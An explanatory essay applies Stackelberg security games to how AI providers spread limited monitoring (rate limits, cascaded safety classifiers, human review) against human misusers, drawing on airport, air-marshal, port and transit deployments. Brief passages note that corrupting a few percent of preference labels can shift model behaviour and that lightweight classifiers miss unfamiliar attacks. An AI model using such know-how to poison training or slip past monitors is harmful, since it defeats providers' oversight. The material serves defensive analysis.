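# Allocating limited monitoring against people who misuse AI systems: what Stackelberg security games offer

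## The monitoring problem and the game that models it

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model in which a defender has too few guards to protect several places, and an attacker learns how the defender tends to spread them before choosing where to strike. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and a rival responds. *Security Games Applied to Real-World* (Jain, An and Tambe) describes software built on these games, which security agencies have used since 2007 for airport checkpoints, air marshals and coast guard patrols, among other things. The software draws up randomised schedules that more often protect the places an attacker is likely to want most.

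Companies that run AI services, or providers, have a similar problem. Some of their users are misusers, people who want help with something harmful that the provider prohibits. No provider can look closely at everything its users send, so it has to decide where to direct its limited scrutiny, and misusers notice what gets blocked and change what they do. Whether mathematics built for airports helps with this depends a lot on what the scrutiny consists of.

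### What a provider has to work with

Providers have three main instruments: rate limits, classifiers and human review.

A rate limit caps the number of queries that one account can send in a given period. It is cheap to run, but it also restricts legitimate customers. A cap low enough to hamper a misuser who needs hundreds of attempts would also stop a business whose software sends thousands of harmless queries an hour. This limits how low a provider can set the cap.

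A classifier is a model that reads a query, a reply or both, and scores how likely the content is to be harmful. The provider picks a threshold, and the system blocks or flags whatever scores above it. A flag is a record that marks a query or an account as suspicious, whether or not the user is told. Recall is the share of harmful queries that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in South-East Asian languages, found that two of the classifiers performed best with a threshold around 0.1, instead of the commonly used 0.5, on a measure that balances recall against the share of flags that are correct.

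In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started instead with the refusal rate they would tolerate. They set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it withstood testers working for bounties. With this approach, recall depends on how many innocent users the company is willing to refuse.

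Classifiers also use computing power. Anthropic's earlier system increased compute by about 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so that refusal rate is close to a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that these drawbacks limited the system's use. Their replacement is a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, but it still accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute because it checked everything. The final version reduced compute further by reusing computations that the main model performs anyway, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how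 the large companies screen traffic, cites an Anthropic estimate that the overhead is now roughly 1% of compute. It also describes a similar system at OpenAI, where a fast classifier detects biological topics and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer.

A cascade already allocates scarce inspection, but it does so deterministically. A query that scores below the lightweight classifier's threshold never gets a closer look. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that some lightweight classifiers were wrong with high confidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack, so harmful queries passed without the escalation that uncertainty would have triggered.

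Human attention is the scarcest of the three. Suppose a service handles a billion queries a day and wrongly flags 0.05% of them. Reviewing those 500,000 false flags at five minutes each would take about 5,200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A better classifier shortens the review queue. OpenAI recently released one that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse, to guide human reviewers. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests with partner companies, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images and caught just as many abusive ones.

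Catching a misuser matters mostly because the provider can then impose a sanction, meaning any cost that it imposes on a misuser it has caught. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties. OpenAI now suspends ChatGPT accounts for 24 hours when users seek material that sexualises children, and repeat offenders risk permanent removal. The most severe sanction is a report to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure, so an outsider cannot tell from it how likely a misuser is to be reported.

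### Targets, coverage and payoffs

Most work on security games uses the definition set out in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). The attacker chooses from a list of targets, such as airport terminals, flights or, for an AI provider, domains of harmful requests. The defender has fewer resources, such as dog teams or reviewers, than there are targets. A pure strategy is a single allocation of those resources, such as dogs in terminals 2 and 5 this morning. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, from which the defender draws the actual one. Any mixed strategy gives each target *t* a coverage *c*ₜ, the probability that *t* is protected. If each resource protects one target, the coverages add up to at most the number of resources.

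Each target carries four payoffs: one for the defender and one for the attacker if the attacked target turns out to be covered, and one for each of them if it does not. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, an attack on a covered target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, and an attack on an uncovered one gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30. What the attacker can expect from target *t* is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by coverage:

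expected payoff = *c*ₜ × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*ₜ) × (payoff if uncovered)

With coverage of one half, the attacker's expected payoff in the example is 10 and the defender's is −7.5. With coverage of three quarters, the attacker's expected payoff is zero, although one attack in four would still succeed.

The definition makes a strong simplifying assumption that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether that target is covered, not on what else the defender was guarding. This makes the games tractable, since a defender can work with one coverage number per target and ignore the allocations behind it. For an AI provider, the assumption seems reasonable when the domains are unrelated, but less reasonable when a misuser can combine requests in several domains into one harmful project.

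The defender moves first and commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker learns the probabilities, but not the outcome of the day's draw, and chooses the target with the highest expected payoff. Researchers disagree about how much real attackers can observe. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment, given that the attacker responds optimally to it.

Announcing a strategy in advance can be an advantage, as a small game in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) shows. One player, the leader, chooses Up or Down, and the other, the follower, chooses Left or Right. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

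| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can credibly commit to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 3. The leader does even better by committing to play Up with 49% probability and Down with 51%. The follower still prefers Right, which has an expected payoff of 0.51 compared with 0.49 for Left, and the leader averages 3.49.

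At exactly 50-50 the follower is indifferent, so the theory needs a rule for ties. The usual rule is that the follower breaks them in the leader's favour, which here gives the leader 3.5. The literature calls the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. A leader who doubts the rule can shift the odds very slightly, so that the follower strictly prefers the desired response, and lose almost nothing. Without such a rule there would be no best commitment here, because the leader could always do slightly better by moving closer to 50-50, from 49.9% to 49.99% and so on.

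All of this depends on the leader committing to a mixed strategy, which means choosing among moves at random with set probabilities. Someone who commits to a fixed move in rock-paper-scissors loses every time to an opponent who knows the move, and a guard who commits to a fixed round is in a similar position. As Kiekintveld and colleagues note, being able to commit to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off in equilibrium.

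### Three domains and one unit of coverage

Suppose a provider is worried about misuse in three domains, which are weapons, malware and spam. A misuser who escapes detection gains 10 from a weapons request, 6 from malware and 2 from spam. A misuser who is caught loses 2 in any domain. The provider has one unit of coverage, enough to inspect every request in one domain or a fraction of the requests in several, and inspection always catches misuse. The numbers are invented, and perfect inspection is a simplifying assumption.

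With coverage *c*, a weapons request is worth 10 − 12*c* to the misuser, because being inspected turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 2. Malware is worth 6 − 8*c* and spam 2 − 4*c*. The misuser picks whichever is worth the most.

| Coverage of weapons, malware, spam | Weapons | Malware | Spam | Misuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 6 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 6 |
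| 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 (in proportion to value) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 | 2.8 |

If monitoring always covers weapons, the most dangerous domain, the misuser switches to malware for a payoff of 6. Splitting coverage evenly also gives the misuser 6, because weapons requests are still the most attractive and the two thirds of a unit assigned to malware and spam achieve nothing. Allocating coverage in proportion to value does much better, but it still wastes the 0.11 assigned to spam, which the misuser had no reason to choose.

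The provider does best by making weapons and malware equally attractive to the misuser. Setting 10 − 12*c* for weapons equal to 6 − 8(1 − *c*) for malware gives *c* = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for malware, and the misuser gets 2.8 either way. Moving coverage from one domain to the other makes the first more attractive, and the misuser goes there.

Spam gets no coverage. A provider might have some trouble defending that in public, but it is the right choice on these numbers, because the misuser gets only 2 from unmonitored spam and can get 2.8 elsewhere despite the monitoring. Spam should get coverage only when the provider has more than about 1.17 units of monitoring. The returns also fall quickly. The first unit lowers the misuser's payoff from 10 to 2.8, and a second would lower it to about 0.18. Reducing it to zero in every domain takes 2.08 units, compared with three for complete inspection.

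The tie between weapons and malware may matter a great deal to the provider. Suppose it loses 100 from an uncaught weapons request, 5 from an uncaught malware request, and nothing from a caught request. At coverage of 0.6 for weapons and 0.4 for malware, its expected loss is 40 if the misuser chooses weapons and 3 if the misuser chooses malware. The tie-breaking rule assumes the misuser chooses malware. To give the misuser a reason to do so, the provider can move one hundredth of a unit of monitoring from malware to weapons. If the provider has the misuser's payoffs right, the misuser's expected payoff is then 2.68 from weapons and 2.88 from malware, and the provider's expected loss rises only from 3 to 3.05.

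The same reasoning works for any number of targets. Kiekintveld and colleagues turned it into an algorithm called ORIGAMI. Rank the targets by what an uncaught attacker would gain. Raise coverage on the most attractive one until it is only as attractive as the next, then raise coverage on both together until they match the one after that, and carry on down the list. Bringing a target's expected payoff down to a level *x* takes coverage of

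*c*ₜ = (payoff if uncovered − *x*) / (payoff if uncovered − payoff if covered)

which for weapons at 2.8 is 7.2 / 12, or 0.6. The process stops when the coverage runs out. It also stops if some target reaches full coverage, since the attacker's payoff there cannot fall any further.

*Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security* (An, Kiekintveld and Jiang) works through an example with four flights and one air marshal. The flights are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an attacker who meets no marshal, and nothing to one who does. Putting the marshal on the first flight with probability 0.25 lowers its expected value to 3, the same as the second flight. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.33 lower the first two flights to 2, the same as the third. Making all four equal would take probabilities of 0.75, 0.66 and 0.5 on the first three, which add up to nearly two marshals. The method therefore divides the remaining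 0.17 among the first three flights in the proportions that keep their expected values equal, and the final probabilities are 0.54, 0.38, 0.08 and 0.

The method sets coverage using only the attacker's payoffs. The defender's losses affect only which of the tied targets the attacker hits. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that the coverage is nevertheless optimal for the defender, provided that covering an attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The proof does not require the two sides to value targets alike, and An and colleagues point out that in real cases they often do not. This is awkward for a provider, which can make some estimate of the damage a given kind of misuse would do, while the method needs an estimate of what the misuse is worth to the misuser.

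The arithmetic is this easy only when each guard can go to any single target. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so each marshal covers a whole tour of flights, which makes some patterns of coverage impossible. Kiekintveld and colleagues describe a guard who can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. No schedule can give targets 1 and 3 half coverage each and leave target 2 uncovered. Coverage numbers chosen separately for each target may therefore match no possible schedule, so a solver has to work with whole allocations. Ten marshals on 100 flights allow 1.7 × 10¹³ of those, compared with roughly 800 in the Los Angeles airport problem. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard once tours cover two flights and marshals differ in the tours they can take, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Practical solvers start with a handful of schedules,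 solve that small game, add the one new schedule that would help the defender most, and repeat until no addition helps. Even so, *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) reports that the best exact solver for air marshals at that time handled about 200 flights, when some 3,500 international flights left the United States each day.

A provider probably avoids most of this difficulty, because a reviewer who reads one conversation does not have to read another. Using specialists who can judge only biology, or only computer security, does not make the game much harder either. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that a game with different types of guards can still be solved quickly if each guard protects a single target.

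### The proposal to use the games for AI safety

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) proposed applying security games to AI. Milind Tambe, one of the four authors, also worked on the airport and air marshal systems. The team criticizes existing safety methods for concentrating on the model and treating the people around it as harmless and passive, when annotators, contributors and users may have aims of their own. They suggest three places where the games could help.

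One target is training data, which includes people's judgements of which answers are better. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1–5% of those judgements can change what a model produces. In their game, the attacker chooses which data to corrupt, and the developer commits in advance to a randomised rule for rechecking samples and annotators. They concede that annotators would never see the whole rule, but treat full observation as a cautious assumption, reasoning that a policy that works despite partial leaks should also work against attackers who know less.

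The game can also model evaluation before release, where the targets are domains such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be frequent but mostly minor, and medical errors rarer but far worse. The game decides how much reviewing effort each domain gets, and the reviewers then test the model in the ordinary way. The adversary may be a person who exploits the lightly tested domains, or may stand for uncertainty about where the failures are. The game is less useful under the second reading, because a bug does not move to the domain with fewer reviewers. If nobody is choosing the target, much of the case for equalising and randomising disappears, leaving a pessimistic way of setting priorities.

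The last is deployment, where a company that runs several models of different ability and cost has to decide which model handles which task. The tasks are the targets, and an attack is either a failure or a hostile prompt aimed at tasks the company has left to its weaker models.

The paper, which appeared in the Blue Sky Ideas track of a conference on multi-agent systems, reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues do not estimate payoffs or compare a game-theoretic allocation with a simpler rule. They acknowledge that the payoffs are mostly unknown and that a company would have to learn them while the system is running. They also note that human reviewers and weaker models make different kinds of mistakes, and that there is no common way to represent both as the defender's resources. Finally, unlike an airport's terminals, the tasks people bring to a language model do not form a fixed list,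 and harm may arise only from a combination of tasks.

Kim and colleagues say little about monitoring what users ask. They mention that the allocation of reviewers could continue after release as ongoing monitoring, and their deployment game allows for hostile prompts. They treat usage quotas only as a constraint on the company's own choice of models, not as a way to slow down misusers. They don't discuss thresholds, bans, or harmless users whom a monitor flags by mistake. Accounting for those users would require changing the game, because its four payoffs describe only what happens when someone attacks. Extra scrutiny of queries would flag more harmless users, whereas an extra dog team in an airport terminal is only a small nuisance to passengers.

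## Airports, flights and ports: systems that guard against rare attacks

Between 2007 and 2011, security agencies in the United States adopted or tested four scheduling systems built on security games. The agencies wanted to guard against terrorist attacks, which are so rare that it is hard to judge how well the systems work.

### Four scheduling systems

Police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to run checkpoints on every road into the airport, and too few dog teams to cover its eight terminals. According to Pita, Jain and colleagues in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, the police used to alternate the checkpoints, so anyone who watched for long enough could have learned the pattern. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to choose which roads to check, and that November they began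 using it to assign the dog teams too.

The roads and terminals are the targets. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues explain in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* that security experts supplied formulae for calculating the payoffs from factors such as passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attack would bring. The police do not know who might attack, so ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, such as a well-funded terrorist group or an amateur, each with its own payoffs and probability. ARMOR assumes that every type knows the police's mixed strategy and responds to it perfectly. These probabilities are partly guesswork, but this may not matter much. In a test with two types, Pita and colleagues found that the best strategy stayed the same whether the second type made up 10% or 90% of attackers.

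Officers can force a checkpoint at a given time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. These overrides can make the schedule less random. Suppose the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and the program picks A and B 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. If an officer forbids C, only A and B are left, so the schedule becomes completely predictable. ARMOR warns officers when an override clashes badly with the probabilities, but leaves the decision to them. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that officers rarely used the override feature, though having it helped win their confidence.

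IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) assigns air marshals to international flights. The Federal Air Marshal Service began a pilot program in October 2009. Each flight needs four payoffs, and one test covered 2,571 flights in a week, so staff would have had to enter 10,284 numbers. Instead they rated attributes that many flights share, using a standard model that divides terrorism risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. This took 114 numbers, however many flights there were. The attacker model is similar to ARMOR's. Staff can change the payoffs of a particular flight if they have intelligence about it, reassign marshals by hand, or draw several schedules from the same mixed strategy and choose one. But a scheduler who keeps redrawing until the result "looks random" will tend to reject schedules with repeats, so the assignments will no longer follow the probabilities the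 program calculated.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security nationally, had a broader problem because its staff carry out hundreds of kinds of security activity besides screening passengers, and cannot do all of them all the time. GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) randomises these activities within an airport. It must therefore represent many threats and many kinds of protection, whereas ARMOR handles one kind of protection at a time. It again assumes a perfectly rational attacker. The TSA was testing an early version at Pittsburgh and Los Angeles in 2009. The developers intended GUARDS for any airport, which makes setting the payoffs a particular burden, since they have to come from experts' knowledge of possible attacks. Pita and colleagues describe building such a model as very labour-intensive. They also argue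 that agencies will not use these systems unless staff can change the inputs, and sometimes the schedule itself.

PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) has scheduled Coast Guard boat patrols in Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues) describes a port divided into nine patrol areas. A patrol leaves its base, visits some of the areas and returns within a time limit. In each area the crew does either a short activity or a longer one that is more likely to catch an attacker. A target on the route is therefore only partly covered. If the activity works half the time, and the defender gets 150 for catching an attacker and −50 for missing one, an attack on a visited target gives the defender 50 on average.

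A firm of risk analysts set the values of Boston's targets based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. For simplicity, the developers assumed that the Coast Guard loses whatever the attacker gains. They dropped the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker and used a quantal response model, in which the attacker is more likely to pick better targets but doesn't always do so.

The first version of PROTECT sent Coast Guard boats to individual targets. Crews felt micromanaged, so the developers grouped nearby targets into areas. ARMOR's developers had made the same mistake with the dog patrols. Coast Guard staff also doubted that PROTECT's schedules were random, because in 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. But if every hour is equally likely, 60 randomly chosen start times will miss about two of the 24 hours on average.

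### Trillions of allocations, 100 probabilities

A solver that treats every allocation as a separate strategy needs a row of payoffs for each one. The earlier example of ten marshals and 100 flights would need about 1.7 × 10¹³ rows. With 20 marshals and 1,000 flights, the number rises to about 10⁴¹ (Tambe, 2022, *Game Theory and Security*, lecture slides), which is more than any computer could list.

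Payoffs depend only on whether the attacked flight has a marshal, so the solver can instead start by finding 100 coverage probabilities, one for each flight, that add up to at most ten, and work out the combinations afterwards.

It then has to turn the probabilities into an assignment. Suppose there are two marshals and three flights, with coverage of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The system can lay these end to end along a line of length 2, so that the first flight runs from 0 to 0.8, the second from 0.8 to 1.5 and the third from 1.5 to 2. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, marks that point and the point 1 further along, and puts a marshal on each flight that has a mark. If the number is below 0.5, the marshals take the first and second flights. Between 0.5 and 0.8 they take the first and third, and above 0.8 the second and third. These pairs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which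 give each flight its required coverage. The same method works for ten marshals and 100 flights.

Setting each flight's coverage directly does not work when marshals have to fly tours, because some sets of coverage numbers then match no possible schedule. Ordóñez and colleagues instead give each permitted tour its own probability and calculate each flight's coverage from those probabilities. When there are too many combinations to do this, the solver adds schedules one at a time, as described earlier. In Tambe's example, it needs about 1,000 of the 10⁴¹ possible schedules.

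PROTECT's developers shortened their list differently, by merging patrols that visit the same areas and do the same things in a different order, and discarding patrols that were never better than some alternative. For 90-minute patrols, this cut the memory needed from 540 megabytes to 20.

### Simulations, patrol records and mock attackers

In a simulation of the dog patrols, three teams scheduled by ARMOR gave the police a higher expected payoff on one of the days tested (1.37) than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability (−1.47). Six teams scheduled by ARMOR gave 4.50.

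Pita and colleagues scored each schedule by its expected payoff against an attacker who responds optimally. ARMOR maximises exactly that payoff, so it could not have lost to a schedule with the same number of dogs. ARMOR with three teams also beat equal probabilities with six, which is more informative but still depends on the payoffs being right. Equal probabilities are also a weak baseline. In the earlier example with three domains of misuse, most of the improvement over an even split came from taking value into account at all, which a provider could do without solving a game.

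Evidence from the airport itself is harder to interpret. Police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people bringing weapons in by car. Tambe lists six finds from January 2009, one of them 16 handguns and 1,000 rounds of ammunition. A police chief told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. There is also little reason to think the people arrested had studied the checkpoints for weeks and worked out the probabilities, as the attacker in the game does.

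The air marshal service carried out an extensive internal review of IRIS before the pilot deployment. Tambe reports that over six months the program's schedules outperformed a human expert's. This is a judgement about schedule quality, as no attacker took part.

In Boston, the developers compared records of real patrols from before and after PROTECT was introduced. Before, patrols peaked on one day of the week and nearly stopped on another, and the most valuable targets got more visits than lesser ones on some days and fewer on others. Afterwards, the quiet day disappeared and the valuable targets got more visits throughout the week. The U.S. Coast Guard also reports that the old patterns had disappeared. This is good evidence that the schedules improved, since anyone watching the harbour could have exploited a weekly gap. Tambe puts the improvement at 350% of the defender's expected payoff,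 but that figure depends on the payoffs in the model.

The Coast Guard also set up a team to think like attackers with ties to al-Qaeda and assess how well the patrols would deter them. The team judged that deterrence was better after PROTECT than before, but it was partly assessing its own work. According to Shieh and colleagues, its advice had helped persuade the developers to stop assuming that attackers are perfectly rational, and it had improved the guidance given to boat crews.

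After PROTECT came into use, port companies remarked that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time". Crews also reported illicit activity in the port, having documented none before, and the developers counted these reports in PROTECT's favour. But a fall in reports could just as easily have passed for successful deterrence, so the change is weak evidence that the system worked.

### What the savings figures measure

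Researchers at CREATE, a centre at the University of Southern California, estimated the monetary value of three of the systems. *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022) gives the costs and median net benefits.

| System | Cost | Median net benefit | What the estimate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.75 million | $529.8 million | A relative increase in security |
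| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | Lower vulnerability at the same cost |
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | Fewer staff at the same level of risk |

The benefits total about $594 million, nearly nine tenths of it from IRIS. Only ARMOR's share is mainly money that an agency no longer has to spend.

Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, itemizes the benefits of ARMOR. Maya assumes that the airport needed four teams before ARMOR and two afterwards. This saves about $2.7 million a year at the regular pay rate, or $3.03 million if a quarter of the work is done at the overtime rate. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000. Most of that is a $130,000 entry for drugs, which is described as 15 more seizures a year at $1,000 each, but that would come to only $15,000. Over ten years the benefits total $31.8 million.

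The calculation leaves out the value of any attacks prevented. This makes it cautious in one way, since preventing a single attack could be worth far more than $30 million. But almost all of the benefit depends on the assumption that two teams scheduled by ARMOR are as good as four without it, and Maya gives no measurement to support this. If halving the teams made the airport less safe, the calculation would not show it.

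The IRIS figure depends on a different assumption. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020), a study of airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals, concludes that, "given the rationality assumption", an analyst can value a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level. Presumably the assumption is that the government had set its budget sensibly, so that the last million dollars it spent on marshals bought about a million dollars' worth of safety. If so, a schedule that gives 10% more protection is worth roughly what it would have cost to hire enough marshals to provide the same increase.

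This is a reasonable way to value a better schedule for an agency that has already decided its guards are worth paying for, but it cannot show that they are. On this reading, the estimated benefit of IRIS would be large even if air marshals had never deterred anyone. Farrow and von Winterfeldt themselves report large uncertainties about how much the systems reduced risk.

PROTECT's figure counts six past years of use and four future ones, but Tambe dates the system to 2011–2017, so some of that future use may never have happened. ARMOR and PROTECT were also CREATE's own products, so it was judging its own work, although von Winterfeldt and colleagues say the analyses had favourable peer reviews. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) gave a wide range for the combined value of ten research products, from $54 million to $877 million, with a median of $385 million.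 ARMOR and PROTECT were two of the ten, but a model that predicts coastal flooding accounted for most of the total.

### Measuring attacks that do not happen

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the air marshals several times. In 2016, GAO found that the service based its deployments partly on risk but could do so better. It recommended that the service document its reasons for choosing international destinations and adopt a consistent name and definition for its coverage score. These problems are more basic than solving a game, because a mixed strategy that is optimal for the flights in the model can still protect the wrong flights if the agency has chosen the destinations badly.

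A year later, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reported that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of passenger prescreening, checkpoints, baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but none for the air marshals, eight years after the IRIS pilot began. An agency can test a scanner or a dog by hiding a dummy bomb in a suitcase. But air marshals are there largely to deter attacks, and there is no similar test for an attack that somebody decided not to attempt.

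Waiting for real attacks is also a poor way to evaluate a schedule. Suppose terrorists would attack a certain airport once every 20 years on average, and a better schedule would halve that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is 61% under the old schedule and 78% under the new one, so ten years without an attack are weak evidence of which schedule is in use. Rejecting the old rate at the usual 5% significance level would take about 60 years without an attack. Even if the new schedule did halve the rate, the chance of no attack in those 60 years would be only 22%.

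Pita and colleagues give three reasons why they could not run a proper trial of the deployed systems. Agencies are reluctant to release data about their own security, it would be unethical to give some travellers worse protection for the sake of an experiment, and nobody can control the economy, world politics or how many attacks terrorists plan. They instead combined expert judgement, statistics from the systems in use, laboratory experiments with human subjects and simulations.

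That is probably the best they could do, and it supports fairly well the modest claim that the old schedules in Los Angeles and Boston had patterns an attacker could have learned, and that the new ones removed them. The larger claim, that optimising against a strategic attacker prevents more attacks than a simple lottery weighted by target value, remains untested. More kinds of evidence would not fix this unless they included a real terrorist who studied the defences and then chose a target or gave up.

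An AI provider that worries about rare catastrophic misuse, such as serious help with a biological weapon, is in much the same position. It can measure its classifiers' recall by sending them test queries, as an agency can test a baggage scanner, but it cannot count the capable people who considered using its service and decided against it. Handling billions of queries does not help, because the provider would need to compare the number of catastrophes under different policies, and it hopes to see none. It also cannot learn much from the number of queries it flags in such a domain, because a fall in flags after a change in monitoring could mean that misusers gave up or that they found a way to avoid detection.

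The developers' three obstacles apply to providers too. A provider that publishes details of its monitoring helps misusers avoid it. It could not responsibly leave some biological weapons queries unmonitored as a control group. New models, including those of competitors, keep changing who uses the service and what they can do with it. Spam and fraud are easier to study, because they are common enough for a provider to try two ways of allocating its reviewers and compare the results.

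## Trains, wildlife parks and roads: field results on frequent offences

Fare evasion, poaching and drink-driving are common enough that researchers can compare ways of scheduling patrols within weeks or months. Most of the trials show whether a schedule sends officers to the right places, which would be just as useful if offenders never changed their habits. The case for security games depends on offenders changing their habits in response to patrols, and fewer trials have tested whether they do.

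### Fare inspections in Los Angeles

When researchers began working with the Los Angeles Metro, passengers could board without passing a ticket gate, and sheriff's officers checked tickets on trains and at stations. Consultants had estimated in 2007 that 6% of riders had no ticket and that evasion cost $5.6 million a year. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues treated fare evasion as a security game with about 300,000 potential attackers a day. Their program, TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), assumes that riders make the same trip every day, know exactly how likely an inspection is, and buy a ticket only if the expected fine is at least as high as the fare. With a fare of $1.50 and a fine of, say, $150, buying a ticket would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of inspection was above 1%. The program looks for patrols that maximize total revenue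 from fares and fines.

The first schedules failed because officers were interrupted in four trials out of five, for example to write a citation. They then missed their next train, which made the rest of the schedule useless. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, replaced the fixed timetable with instructions for every combination of station and time, which officers carried on a smartphone. After a delay, the phone gave them a new schedule from wherever they were.

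In simulations, a 5% chance of delay raised evasion from 11% to 74% if officers abandoned their schedule after an interruption, but hardly raised it if they could update the schedule. The jump was so large partly because the simulated riders all responded perfectly, so everyone on a trip stopped paying at once if inspections fell slightly below the break-even probability. Real riders would presumably react more gradually.

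The team then ran a trial on the Blue line, which has 22 stations, over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. A pair of officers patrolled for up to two hours a day. They used schedules from the game on 11 days and schedules that chose each move uniformly at random on the other 10. The researchers did not tell them which kind they were using. Delays forced the officers to update their schedules 34 times. They could also abandon an unpromising location and restart from a better one, which they did eight times with the random schedules and never with the game schedules.

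| Average per 30 minutes | Game-based schedules | Uniform random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures (warnings, citations and arrests) | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Captures as a share of passengers checked | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Officers using the game-based schedules made 63% more captures, but they also checked 59% more passengers and caught almost the same share of them. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from sending officers where there were more riders. The game used ridership data that the uniform schedules left out, although the officers' own adjustments partly made up for the omission.

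Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that a schedule that followed the crowds might have done as well or better, and say they had no time to test one. They expect that riders would eventually learn where such a schedule sent officers and avoid paying elsewhere. This is plausible, but the trial was too short to show it. They also acknowledge that riders had no real chance to work out the inspection probabilities, so the trial could not test how riders respond to a commitment.

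Captures would also be a poor measure in a longer trial, because TRUSTS is meant to get people to buy tickets, and if it worked, officers would catch fewer evaders. Over three weeks, captures mostly measure how well a schedule helps officers find people who were already evading fares.

The difference in captures was statistically significant, but the test treated each half-hour of patrolling as independent, even though half-hours on the same day shared the same officers and the same kind of schedule. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the schedules alternated by day or by week. If they alternated by week, there were only about four periods to compare, and one unusual week could have affected the result a lot.

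*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a much larger counter-terrorism exercise in which the sheriff's department also took part. Eighty officers in 23 teams patrolled ten stations. For three hours they followed schedules made by people, and after an hour's debriefing they followed game-based schedules for another three. Every half-hour, observers at each station rated their agreement with 12 statements about its security. The game-based schedules scored higher on 11 of the 12.

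The human-made schedules always came first. By the time the officers switched to the game's schedules, they had practised for three hours and discussed how it went. The observers had spent the same three hours getting used to the questionnaire, and it was a different time of day. Any of these could have raised the scores. Starting half of the stations with the game's schedules, or repeating the exercise in reverse order, would have helped to separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of going second. Even then, the ratings would only have measured how secure the stations looked to observers. The same team also tested a schedule against ordinary crime for two days. Officers issued five citations and made two arrests, but there was no other schedule to compare it with.

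### Predicting where poachers set snares

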